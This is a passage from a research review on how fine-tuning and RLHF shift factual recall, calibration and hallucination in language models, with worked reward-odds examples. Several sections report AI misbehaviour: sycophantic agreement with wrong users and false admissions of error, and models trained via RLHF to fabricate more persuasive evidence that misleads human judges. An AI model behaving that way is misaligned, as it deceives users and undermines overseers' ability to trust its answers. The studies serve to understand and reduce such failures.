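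To separate these, they assigned invented places to real countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million new facts, accuracy on the held-out facts dropped by 39 points when the invented places had place-like names, but by only about 4 when they had random identifiers.

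A version with 10,000 facts added two intermediate kinds of name. The similarity in the table is the average cosine similarity between the base model's representations of the invented places and its representations of real cities. A value of 1 means that the representations point in the same direction.

| Invented place | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
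| Place-like name with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Place-like name with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Place-like name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

These results favour interference over a simple capacity limit, because a million facts should take up a lot of storage whatever the places are called.

To explain the pattern, Kaplan and colleagues model the network as an associative memory, in which each subject has a vector called a key and the memory maps keys to answers. For keys of length 1, a training step on a new fact changes the logits for an old subject by

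change for old subject = change for new subject × ρ

where ρ is the overlap (the cosine similarity) between the two keys. Suppose the logit for Italy is 2 higher than the logit for Greece when the subject is Milan. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" then raises Greece by 3 relative to Italy for Bergadena. If the keys have an overlap of 0.7, Greece also gains 2.1 for Milan, and the model now places Milan in Greece. If the overlap is 0.1, Greece gains only 0.3 and Italy stays ahead.

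With many new facts, the pushes towards different countries partly cancel. In the theory, what remains grows with the sum of the squared overlaps. This formula doesn't match the measured forgetting if we use the measured similarities as the overlaps. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 would have a sum of at least 200,000, while the sum for 10,000 place-like names could not exceed 10,000. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused a loss of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the place-like names. Perhaps much of the measured similarity is common to all names and does not cause interference. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as qualitative, and the experiments support interference better than they support this formula.

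Interference may also extend beyond similar names. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes Sun and colleagues' finding that newly learned answers become much more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

### Learning new facts without the damage

If learning shifts the model's other answers, a penalty on such shifts should help. Kaplan and colleagues tried self-distillation, which adds a second term to the usual loss:

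L = L_task + λ × KL(teacher‖student)

The teacher is a frozen copy of the model, taken after one pass over the known facts, and the student is the model in training. The KL term, calculated on the training examples, penalises the student for moving away from the teacher's token probabilities. This penalty reduced the drop in accuracy on held-out facts from about 15 points to about 2. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% in ordinary fine-tuning.

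Methods that restrict changes to the weights worked less well than self-distillation. The best of them left accuracy on the held-out facts at 83.4%, compared with 90.8% for self-distillation. Applying the self-distillation penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked about as well as using the whole vocabulary, whereas 76 random tokens gave no benefit. The penalty therefore seems to help by preserving the balance of probability between the plausible answers.

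If developers don't want the model to learn the new facts, they can update only its attention layers, which move information between tokens. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and accuracy on the held-out facts stayed at 93.1%. Updating only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, caused as much forgetting as updating the whole model.

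The benefit of self-distillation was less clear on realistic data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. Accuracy on held-out facts fell 7.4 percentage points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points with self-distillation. But compared with the base model, ordinary fine-tuning lost only 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 test questions, which could be due to chance.

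### Confident errors about new people

Models can become too confident about unfamiliar names even before fine-tuning. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers from scratch on invented biographies, with facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer. The models learned in three phases. They first learned how common each date or employer was overall, and gave everyone the same spread of probabilities. Their performance then stayed level for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. They learned which facts belonged to which person only after this plateau.

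As soon as the models began to learn facts about individuals, they also became overconfident about people they had never seen. Before that, their errors about such people were scattered, which is optimal under maximum likelihood when a model has no information. Afterwards the errors became more concentrated, with too much probability on particular wrong answers, although the models were still less confident about these people than about those they had seen.

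The set-up may partly explain this. The training biographies were all about one fixed group of people, so the loss never penalised overconfidence about anyone else. Ordinary text keeps introducing new people, so pretraining on it should reduce this overconfidence, though perhaps not eliminate it.

The overconfidence also made it harder to add new people later. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new biographies, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial collapse. Attention patterns barely changed, and a simple network with no attention layers showed the same behaviour. Zucchet and colleagues therefore attribute the collapse to changes in the feed-forward layers, which fits Kaplan and colleagues'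 finding that updating those layers alone was enough to cause forgetting.

### Forgetting and guessing are different errors

Kaplan and colleagues say that the results for random identifiers are hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural account. If training on unfamiliar facts taught the model to ignore what it had stored, the identifiers should have caused as much forgetting as the place-like names, but they caused less. This is good evidence that interference causes the forgetting, and it weakens Gekhman and colleagues' interpretation of their results.

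Kaplan and colleagues' result is much weaker evidence against Schulman's argument. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered that question correctly before fine-tuning, whereas Schulman's argument is mainly about questions whose answers the model never knew. A model that has learned to invent a title for the Han Solo film can still give the genre of *Star Wars*, so its accuracy on well-known facts need not fall. The main experiments also did not measure how often the model declined to answer, so they could not detect a new tendency to guess.

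Kang and colleagues' experiments are more relevant to guesses of this kind, and they support the argument. When the researchers changed the example answers to unfamiliar questions, the model's answers to other unfamiliar questions changed too. Some developers have acted on the same idea. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google, in its report on Gemma 2, credits examples of refusals with improving factuality. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

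A direct test of both accounts would start with a model that already declines questions about obscure people. Researchers could fine-tune it on facts about random identifiers, which cause little forgetting, and then ask about obscure people again. If the model began to guess while still answering questions about well-known facts correctly, that would support Schulman's account. If it still declined, the account might be wrong, or the identifiers might look too unlike people's names for the habit of guessing to carry over.

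## How RLHF reweights the distribution and disturbs its calibration

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. In RLHF, people compare answers, usually ones that a model produced, and training then makes the kinds of answer they prefer more probable. Whether "I don't know" becomes more or less probable depends on whether people prefer it to a confident guess.

### From comparisons to a reward

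Raters see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

This is the softmax applied to two scores. Only the difference between the scores matters, and it equals the logarithm of the odds that raters choose a over b. If they choose a over b 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3, and a's score is log(7/3) ≈ 0.847 higher than b's.

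Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood too. The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose. As in pretraining, the best model reproduces the frequencies in its data, which here are how often raters choose each answer. A true answer therefore scores higher than a false one only if raters choose it more often.

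The formula also hides disagreement among raters. If seven raters in ten always choose a date and the other three always choose "I don't know", the difference in scores is the same as if all ten chose the date 70% of the time.

### The objective and its optimum

Next, developers train the language model to score highly without moving too far from the reference model, which is the model that RLHF starts from. If π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, the objective for each prompt is to maximise

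J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π

The first term is the average score of the model's own answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the positive number β sets its size. Without the penalty, the model would maximize the objective by giving the highest-scoring answer a probability of 100%.

This is the reversed KL divergence, with the model first. Pretraining can't use it, but RLHF can, because the reference model assigns a probability to every answer. As before, the reversal makes the penalty for dropping an answer small. If the reference model answers "I don't know" 10% of the time, the divergence for a model that never gives that answer can be as low as −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats.

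The best possible model has a simple form:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, rearrange the formula to give r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z, and substitute it into the objective. The reference model cancels out, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so J is highest at π\*.

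Z also cancels when we compare two answers. With Bradley–Terry scores, this gives a rule that is easier to use:

new odds of a over b = old odds × (odds that raters prefer a to b)^(1/β)

When β is 1, RLHF multiplies the model's old odds of giving one answer over another by the odds that raters prefer it. When β is 0.1, it first raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, so even a slight preference has a large effect. If raters prefer a date to "I don't know" 55% of the time, the model's odds of giving the date over "I don't know" rise by a factor of about 7.4.

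Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed a method, known as DPO, that aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. The rearranged formula expresses the reward in terms of the probabilities of the optimal model and the reference model. Substituting it into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

log odds that raters prefer a to b = β × [log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − log(π(b)/π_ref(b))]

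DPO again uses maximum likelihood, adjusting π until these odds fit the raters' choices. If raters choose *a* 70% of the time, the difference in brackets must be 0.847/β, which gives the same change in odds as before.

### The birthday example

We can apply the rule to the model that answers a question about an obscure birthday with "I don't know" 10% of the time and spreads the other 90% evenly over 365 dates. Suppose the raters can't check the date, so every date gets the same score.

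| What raters prefer | β | "I don't know" | False date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | – | 10% | 89.8% |
| A date, 70% of the time | 1 | 4.5% | 95.2% |
| A date, 70% of the time | 0.1 | 0.002% | 99.7% |
| "I don't know", 70% of the time | 1 | 20.6% | 79.2% |
| "I don't know", 70% of the time | 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The odds that the model gives a date rather than abstaining start at 9 to 1. If raters prefer dates 70% of the time, training multiplies those odds by 7/3 when β is 1, which makes them 21 to 1, and by about 4,800 when β is 0.1. The same objective can therefore nearly eliminate false birthdays or nearly eliminate abstention, depending on what raters prefer. The 70% is invented, and raters' real preferences would have to be measured.

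In all four cases, the reward model gives the right date and any wrong date the same reward, so RLHF leaves the odds between them unchanged. RLHF changes how often the model gives a date, but when the model does give one, it is still wrong 364 times out of 365.

Myths are different, because raters may recognise them. One example is the model that puts 60% on the myth that people use only 10% of their brains and 40% on the truth. If raters prefer the truth 70% of the time, the myth falls to 39% when β is 1 and to 0.03% when β is 0.1. If they prefer the myth 70% of the time, it rises to 78% and 99.99% respectively. RLHF can remove or worsen a concentrated error that maximum likelihood training would preserve.

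### Why real training misses the optimum

The formula describes the optimal model, which real training doesn't reach. One reason is that reinforcement learning usually samples answers from the model, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable, so an answer the model almost never gives is hard to reinforce. Suppose the reference model gives the answer "I don't know" only 0.01% of the time, but raters prefer it 70% of the time. With β at 0.1, the optimal model would give it 32% of the time. But at the start of training it would come up only about once in 10,000 samples, so training might end before the model had learned much from it.

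Similar problems occur in reasoning models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026), a survey, describes a theoretical analysis of reinforcement learning in which tokens that the model already samples and that earn high rewards gain probability quickly. If the best token starts out improbable, its probability barely changes until much later. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when a model's stated confidence starts out concentrated on a few values, reinforcement learning explores too few alternatives to correct it. The paper proposes using supervised fine-tuning to broaden the range of values before reinforcement learning.

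Raters also make a limited number of comparisons. If ten raters compare a date with "I don't know" and all ten choose the date, the score difference that best fits their choices is infinite. The optimal model would then never abstain, however large β was. Developers can avoid this by stopping training early or penalising extreme scores, but the score difference then depends partly on when they stop or how strongly they penalise.

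Finally, reward models make mistakes on answers that no rater has compared. Suppose the reward model happens to score 3 July 0.5 higher than every other date. With β at 1, this has little effect, and 3 July still gets less than 0.5% of the probability on dates. With β at 0.1, its odds against each other date rise by a factor of 148, and it gets 29%, so a small scoring error has moved probability that was spread over many dates onto one.

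### How a reward can make a model overconfident

Suppose a model answers a set of questions that each have two options. It gives its first choice a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time, so it is calibrated. Now suppose the reward model has learned from similar text and predicts that raters would prefer the model's first choice 70% of the time, whether or not it is right. With β at 1, RLHF raises the odds of the first choice from 7/3 to 49/9, which is a probability of 84.5%. With β at 0.1, the probability rises to 99.99%. The first choice hasn't changed, so it is still right only 70% of the time.

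In this example, the score is the logarithm of the reference probability, plus a constant. Whenever that is true, the optimal model is

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

RLHF then has the same effect as lowering the temperature over whole answers from 1 to β/(1 + β). When β is 1, this temperature is 0.5, so applying a temperature of 2 to the resulting distribution over whole answers would restore the original exactly.

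But RLHF doesn't have to produce overconfidence. If the reward favoured the right option instead, with the same 7-to-3 odds and β at 1, the model would put 84.5% on its first choice when that was right and 50% when it was wrong. Every answer it gave 84.5% would then be right, so it would be underconfident on those questions.

Raising the temperature also can't undo every change. In the birthday example where raters prefer dates and β is 1, restoring "I don't know" to 10% requires lowering the temperature over whole answers to about 0.77, because "I don't know" is still more probable than any single date. The two-option questions would require a temperature of 2, so no single setting repairs both.

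### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known measurement comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after post-training, the fine-tuning and RLHF that follow pretraining, on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For every question, it recorded the probability the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D. It then calculated the expected calibration error (ECE). Predictions are grouped by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. If a model gives 90% to each of a hundred answers and 70 are right, the gap for that group is 0.20.

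The error rose from 0.007 for the pretrained model to 0.074 after post-training. The second figure is large for this measure, which gives low numbers partly because it covers all four options, including those the model almost rules out. A model with GPT-4's overall MMLU accuracy of 86.4% would have an error of only about 0.068 if it put 100% on one option every time. Post-training had little effect on accuracy, at least on other tests. The two versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of professional and academic exams.

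The figure doesn't show that RLHF makes models hallucinate, though it is often cited as evidence for that. The test had only four possible answers and no way to abstain, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-4 would make up a birthday. The figure also compares one early model before and after all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

A year earlier, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) had reported that Anthropic's RLHF models also looked miscalibrated at first, but that a simple temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several evaluations. We would expect this if RLHF had mainly sharpened the distribution, as in the two-option example, because sharpening keeps the ranking of the answers and changes only the scale of their probabilities.

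Kadavath and colleagues also tested how well models judge their own knowledge. Larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, though replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration considerably worse. On open questions, the models proposed answers and then estimated P(True), the probability that a given answer was correct. These estimates improved when the models first saw several of their own sampled answers. The researchers also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one, and the models did this well. Training that rewards abstention could make use of this ability.

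More recent models show the same loss of calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used MMLU to compare the base and post-trained versions of six open models from 2024 and 2025. The post-trained versions answered in the chat format that users normally see.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
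|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Post-training raised accuracy and worsened calibration in every model. The chat format caused only a small part of the worsening. Without it, post-training raised calibration error by 0.131 on average, and adding it raised the error by another 0.027.

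These calibration errors seem to cover only the model's top answer to each question, so they aren't comparable with GPT-4's. The smaller Gemma model, for instance, was right 58% of the time, and its error of 0.42 is about what it would get if it were almost certain of every answer.

The test was probably small as well. Fifteen of the study's 18 accuracy figures are multiples of 1/285, which suggests 285 questions, or five for each of MMLU's subjects. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a calibration error of a few hundredths, so most of the base models may have been almost perfectly calibrated. The largest increases in calibration error are far too big to be noise.

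We don't have the same comparison for today's strongest closed models, because their developers generally don't release the base versions.

### Which part of training is responsible

Comparing a base model with a finished chat model doesn't separate the effects of RLHF from those of supervised fine-tuning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why these effects should differ, along with some evidence.

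Nakkiran and colleagues extend the earlier argument that a model at a minimum of the loss has a small δ. If a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce the loss. They prove that a model's confidence in its top answer is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. The adjustment can depend on how confident the model is, but not on which answer is right.

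The adjustments in their proof are exponential tilts, which multiply each answer's probability by the exponential of some number and then rescale. The RLHF optimum is also an exponential tilt, with r(x, y)/β as the number. But the reward determines this tilt, so RLHF can raise a calibrated model's log loss. The theory predicts calibration after cross-entropy training, including supervised fine-tuning, but makes no prediction for models trained on rewards.

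To test this on open questions, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and, like Farquhar and colleagues, grouped those with the same meaning. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and these were typically overconfident.

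One study compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated, while the version also trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated. This is the most direct evidence that preference training caused the miscalibration, but it comes from one small model and from DPO, which does not use reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

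Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also appears to increase overconfidence, although it relies on a program that checks the final answer rather than on human preferences. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this training raised models' confidence on mathematical problems and worsened their overconfidence. The models had errors above 0.3 even before this training, so it was not the only cause.

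Reasoning can disturb calibration even without reward training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on mathematical problems when they answered immediately, but underconfident when they first wrote out their working. Under their theory, a model should be calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes anything, but on a problem with many steps it often can't. To test this, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution from the question alone. The models for which the add-on predicted well were also better calibrated.

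### Confidence stated in words

Since post-training distorts token probabilities, we could instead ask a model to state its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that the confidence post-trained models stated was better calibrated than their token probabilities. For example, a model might assign 99% probability to an answer but state 80% confidence in it, and the stated figure would tend to be closer to its real accuracy.

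Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' own results are less encouraging. They showed each model the four options in turn and asked how likely each was to be correct. In all six post-trained models, stated percentages had a larger error than P(True), with errors of 0.41 and 0.11 for the larger Llama model. Base models also did worse with stated percentages than with P(True), so post-training isn't the only reason stated confidence is unreliable.

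This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because the test was unusually hard on models that tend to agree. Three of the four options were always wrong, so a model that said "90%" every time would have an error of 0.65. Four of the six models had errors at least that large.

The same study found that a model's confidence depends on who seems to have given the answer. P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared in the model's own turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's turn. The gap was 26.8 points when the model rated its confidence on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right, which reduced the average error for P(True) by 0.098.

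This change is easy to make, but it may not help models tell right answers from wrong ones. Only a quarter of the options in the test were correct and the models were overconfident, so anything that lowered their confidence in right and wrong answers alike would have reduced the error.

### Wrong answers with high certainty

Simhi and colleagues found cases in which models gave false answers with high certainty despite having the right knowledge. Sharpening could produce some of them. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, and the reward favours them in the same proportions. With β at 0.1, RLHF raises the wrong answer's probability to 98.9%. Repeated sampling would often have turned up the right answer before RLHF, but it almost never does afterwards.

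This remains a hypothesis, because a false answer can be highly probable for other reasons, such as a common myth in the training text. To test it, researchers would need to ask the model the same questions after each stage of training and count how many wrong answers went from low to high probability.

*From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) gives some idea of how common confident errors are after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The researchers found the highest entropy H among the numbers a model calculated while solving a problem, and defined confidence as e^(−H), so an even split between two numbers gives a confidence of 50%. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, confidence was above 50% for 24.4% of wrong answers and 20.1% of right ones. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 12.3% and 13.1%. High confidence by this measure was therefore almost no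 guide to whether an answer was right.

A modified form of training reduced the Llama model's share of confident wrong answers to 15.3% and raised its share of confident right answers to 32.1%. Training on rewards can therefore improve calibration if it is designed to.

### When losing calibration is an improvement

Departing from the base distribution can be good, as it was for the earlier model that abstained on the 20 unknown people. In the birthday example with β at 0.1, the model's KL divergence from the reference model is 2.28 nats if raters prefer "I don't know" and 0.105 nats if they prefer dates. The model trained on the preference for "I don't know" gives a false date only 0.2% of the time, so it is more honest than the other, even though it is far less calibrated to text in which people usually give a date.

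Vempala made a similar point about GPT-4 in a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, saying that post-training reduces hallucination, "as it should", but also reduces calibration. In OpenAI's figure, the loss of calibration was a mismatch between the model's confidence in an answer and the chance that the answer was right. Abstention can't explain this loss, because the test didn't allow the model to abstain.

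Good calibration in this second sense doesn't prevent false answers either. The model that almost always gives a date is almost perfectly calibrated, but 99.7% of its answers are false.

Overconfidence can even reduce the number of errors. In the two-option example, the calibrated model samples its first choice 70% of the time and the other option 30%, so its answers are right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). After RLHF, it samples its first choice more often, and its accuracy rises to 64% with β at 1 and 70% with β at 0.1. Similarly, when Nakkiran and colleagues' base models wrote out their working on school-level mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right. The models counted as miscalibrated because they gave that answer in well below 100% of samples.

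Overconfidence removes a warning sign for users and developers. Suppose a system withholds any answer with a confidence below 75%. It would withhold the calibrated model's first choices, which have a confidence of 70%. If reweighting raised their confidence to 84.5%, the system would show them to the user, although 30% would still be wrong. Methods that look for disagreement between samples would also miss more errors.

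*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that post-training keeps damaging calibration because developers optimise what they measure and generally don't measure calibration. The argument is persuasive for systems that rely on a confidence score. But calibration would be a poor target by itself, since a model can achieve it on a four-option multiple-choice test by giving every option a probability of 25%.

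Developers can sometimes recover the lost information by rescaling the probabilities, as Kadavath and colleagues did with temperature. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o gave a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini did so on 45.7%. After recalibration, GPT-4o's calibration error was at most 0.048 on every benchmark. But rescaling that uses only the raw confidence must give all the questions at 1.0 the same new value, which can match their average accuracy without distinguishing the right answers from the wrong ones.

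## What human raters and reward models prefer, and the effect on factual accuracy

RLHF can make false answers rarer or more common, depending on what raters choose and what the reward model learns from their choices. Most of the research on this dates from 2022 to 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced. It is more informative about raters, whose habits change more slowly, than about current models.

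### How a false answer can win a comparison

Suppose raters compare a true answer in cautious wording with a false one in confident wording. If they notice the error, they choose the true answer. Otherwise they judge by the wording and choose the confident answer 70% of the time. If they notice 60% of errors, they choose the true answer in 72% of comparisons (60% plus 30% of the remaining 40%). If they notice 20% of errors, they choose it in only 44%, and the false answer gets the higher reward.

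Raters may also notice an error but care more about something else, such as friendliness or detail. If they notice 60% of errors but still choose the false answer in half of those cases, they choose the true answer only 42% of the time.

Even when raters judge well, the reward model may not generalise their judgement to new facts. A rater who knows that Einstein was born in Ulm can reject "Vienna", but that choice gives the reward model no information about anyone else's birthplace. Confident wording is recognisable in any answer, so on facts it hasn't learned, the reward model might reward only confident wording, as if the true answer won 30% of comparisons.

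The table applies the rule for how RLHF changes the odds, with β at 0.1. All the percentages are invented.

| Case | Comparisons the true answer wins | Its odds against the false answer after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Raters notice 60% of errors | 72% | about 12,600 times higher |
| Raters notice 20% of errors | 44% | about 11 times lower |
| Raters notice 60% but overlook half of those | 42% | about 25 times lower |
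| The reward model learns only the preference for confident wording | 30% | about 4,800 times lower |

A model that has learned the answer can state it confidently and satisfy the preferences for both truth and confidence. These preferences are harder to reconcile when the model doesn't know the answer, because it must then either guess confidently or admit that it doesn't know.

### Errors that raters miss

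*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether confident wording hides errors. The researchers had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do things. They gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously, authoritatively, or in simpler or more complex language. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked a subset of 300. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding answers in which the model refused the request.

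| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in authoritative ones. The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative answers, where the crowdworkers marked the fewest. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the cautious answers contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

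The percentages are rough. They match whole numbers of errors in samples of 48 to 59 answers, so 12.5% and 24.6% probably represent about 6 and 14 errors. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis and acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to attribute to a small sample.

The crowdworkers could have caught many of these errors by checking Wikipedia or Google, as their instructions required. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, so they had little reason to spend long on it. Better pay and more time might solve much of this problem for facts that are easy to look up, but would help less with an obscure birthday, which may not appear in any source the rater can find.

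Training could also make errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge model outputs from before and after RLHF. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, they had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program was correct. The table shows how often the judges accepted wrong outputs.

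| Task | Source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | the two easiest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the model's accuracy barely changed, but people judged its outputs correct 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often. With the first reward, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The model had also made up evidence before RLHF, but afterwards the evidence it made up was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent.

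These results may be weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found what they describe as major bugs, which made the set-up unrealistic and easy to exploit. In their account of the first reward, the reward model received the question and the two answers but apparently not the passage. If so, it had almost no way to tell which answer was right and could learn little except which arguments sounded persuasive.

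Chandna and colleagues corrected the problems in one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, reran it, and found no evidence for the original claims. They reran only that experiment, and they do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Wen and colleagues also ran a version in which the reward depended on whether the output was correct. That version improved accuracy, and its errors misled people far less often. Their study therefore supports a narrower claim, that a reward based on little information about what is true can train a model to be persuasive instead of accurate.

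### Preferences that compete with accuracy

In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues compared the overall scores that one group of crowdworkers gave to 900 answers with the errors that another group found in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. The second group was able to catch these errors, but we can't tell whether the first group missed them or didn't mind them.

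Raters penalized refusals, so they might also dislike "I don't know". But the study's example of a refusal was "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that", and people may be more tolerant of a model that admits it lacks a fact. The experiment also suggests an easy way to improve the rating process, because people's overall scores followed specific errors more closely when they looked for those errors first.

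Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 also wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user questioned its correct answer.

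"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human preferences encourage models to agree with users. It used GPT-4 to label the answers in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although truthfulness also helped an answer win. No feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but with a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, even a 56% preference multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the alternative by about 11.

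More recent work suggests that much of this preference is harmless. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, as a percentage of all comparisons, including ties.

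| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public, while Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to capture diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and limited to certain kinds of claims and datasets. They argue that this undermines the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter users.

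The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer in HH-RLHF 59% of the time, close to the effect size Sharma and colleagues found. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that much of this preference concerns claims that deserved agreement, but they warn that a reward model could still learn the cruder rule that agreement is good. The eight types of claim in their main comparison also don't include false factual claims, which matter most for hallucination.

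Some sycophancy comes from sources other than raters. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training.

Raters also seem to like familiar-sounding text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang et al. (2025) found that raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that learned people's preferences perfectly would therefore learn this bias too, and collecting more comparisons would not remove it.

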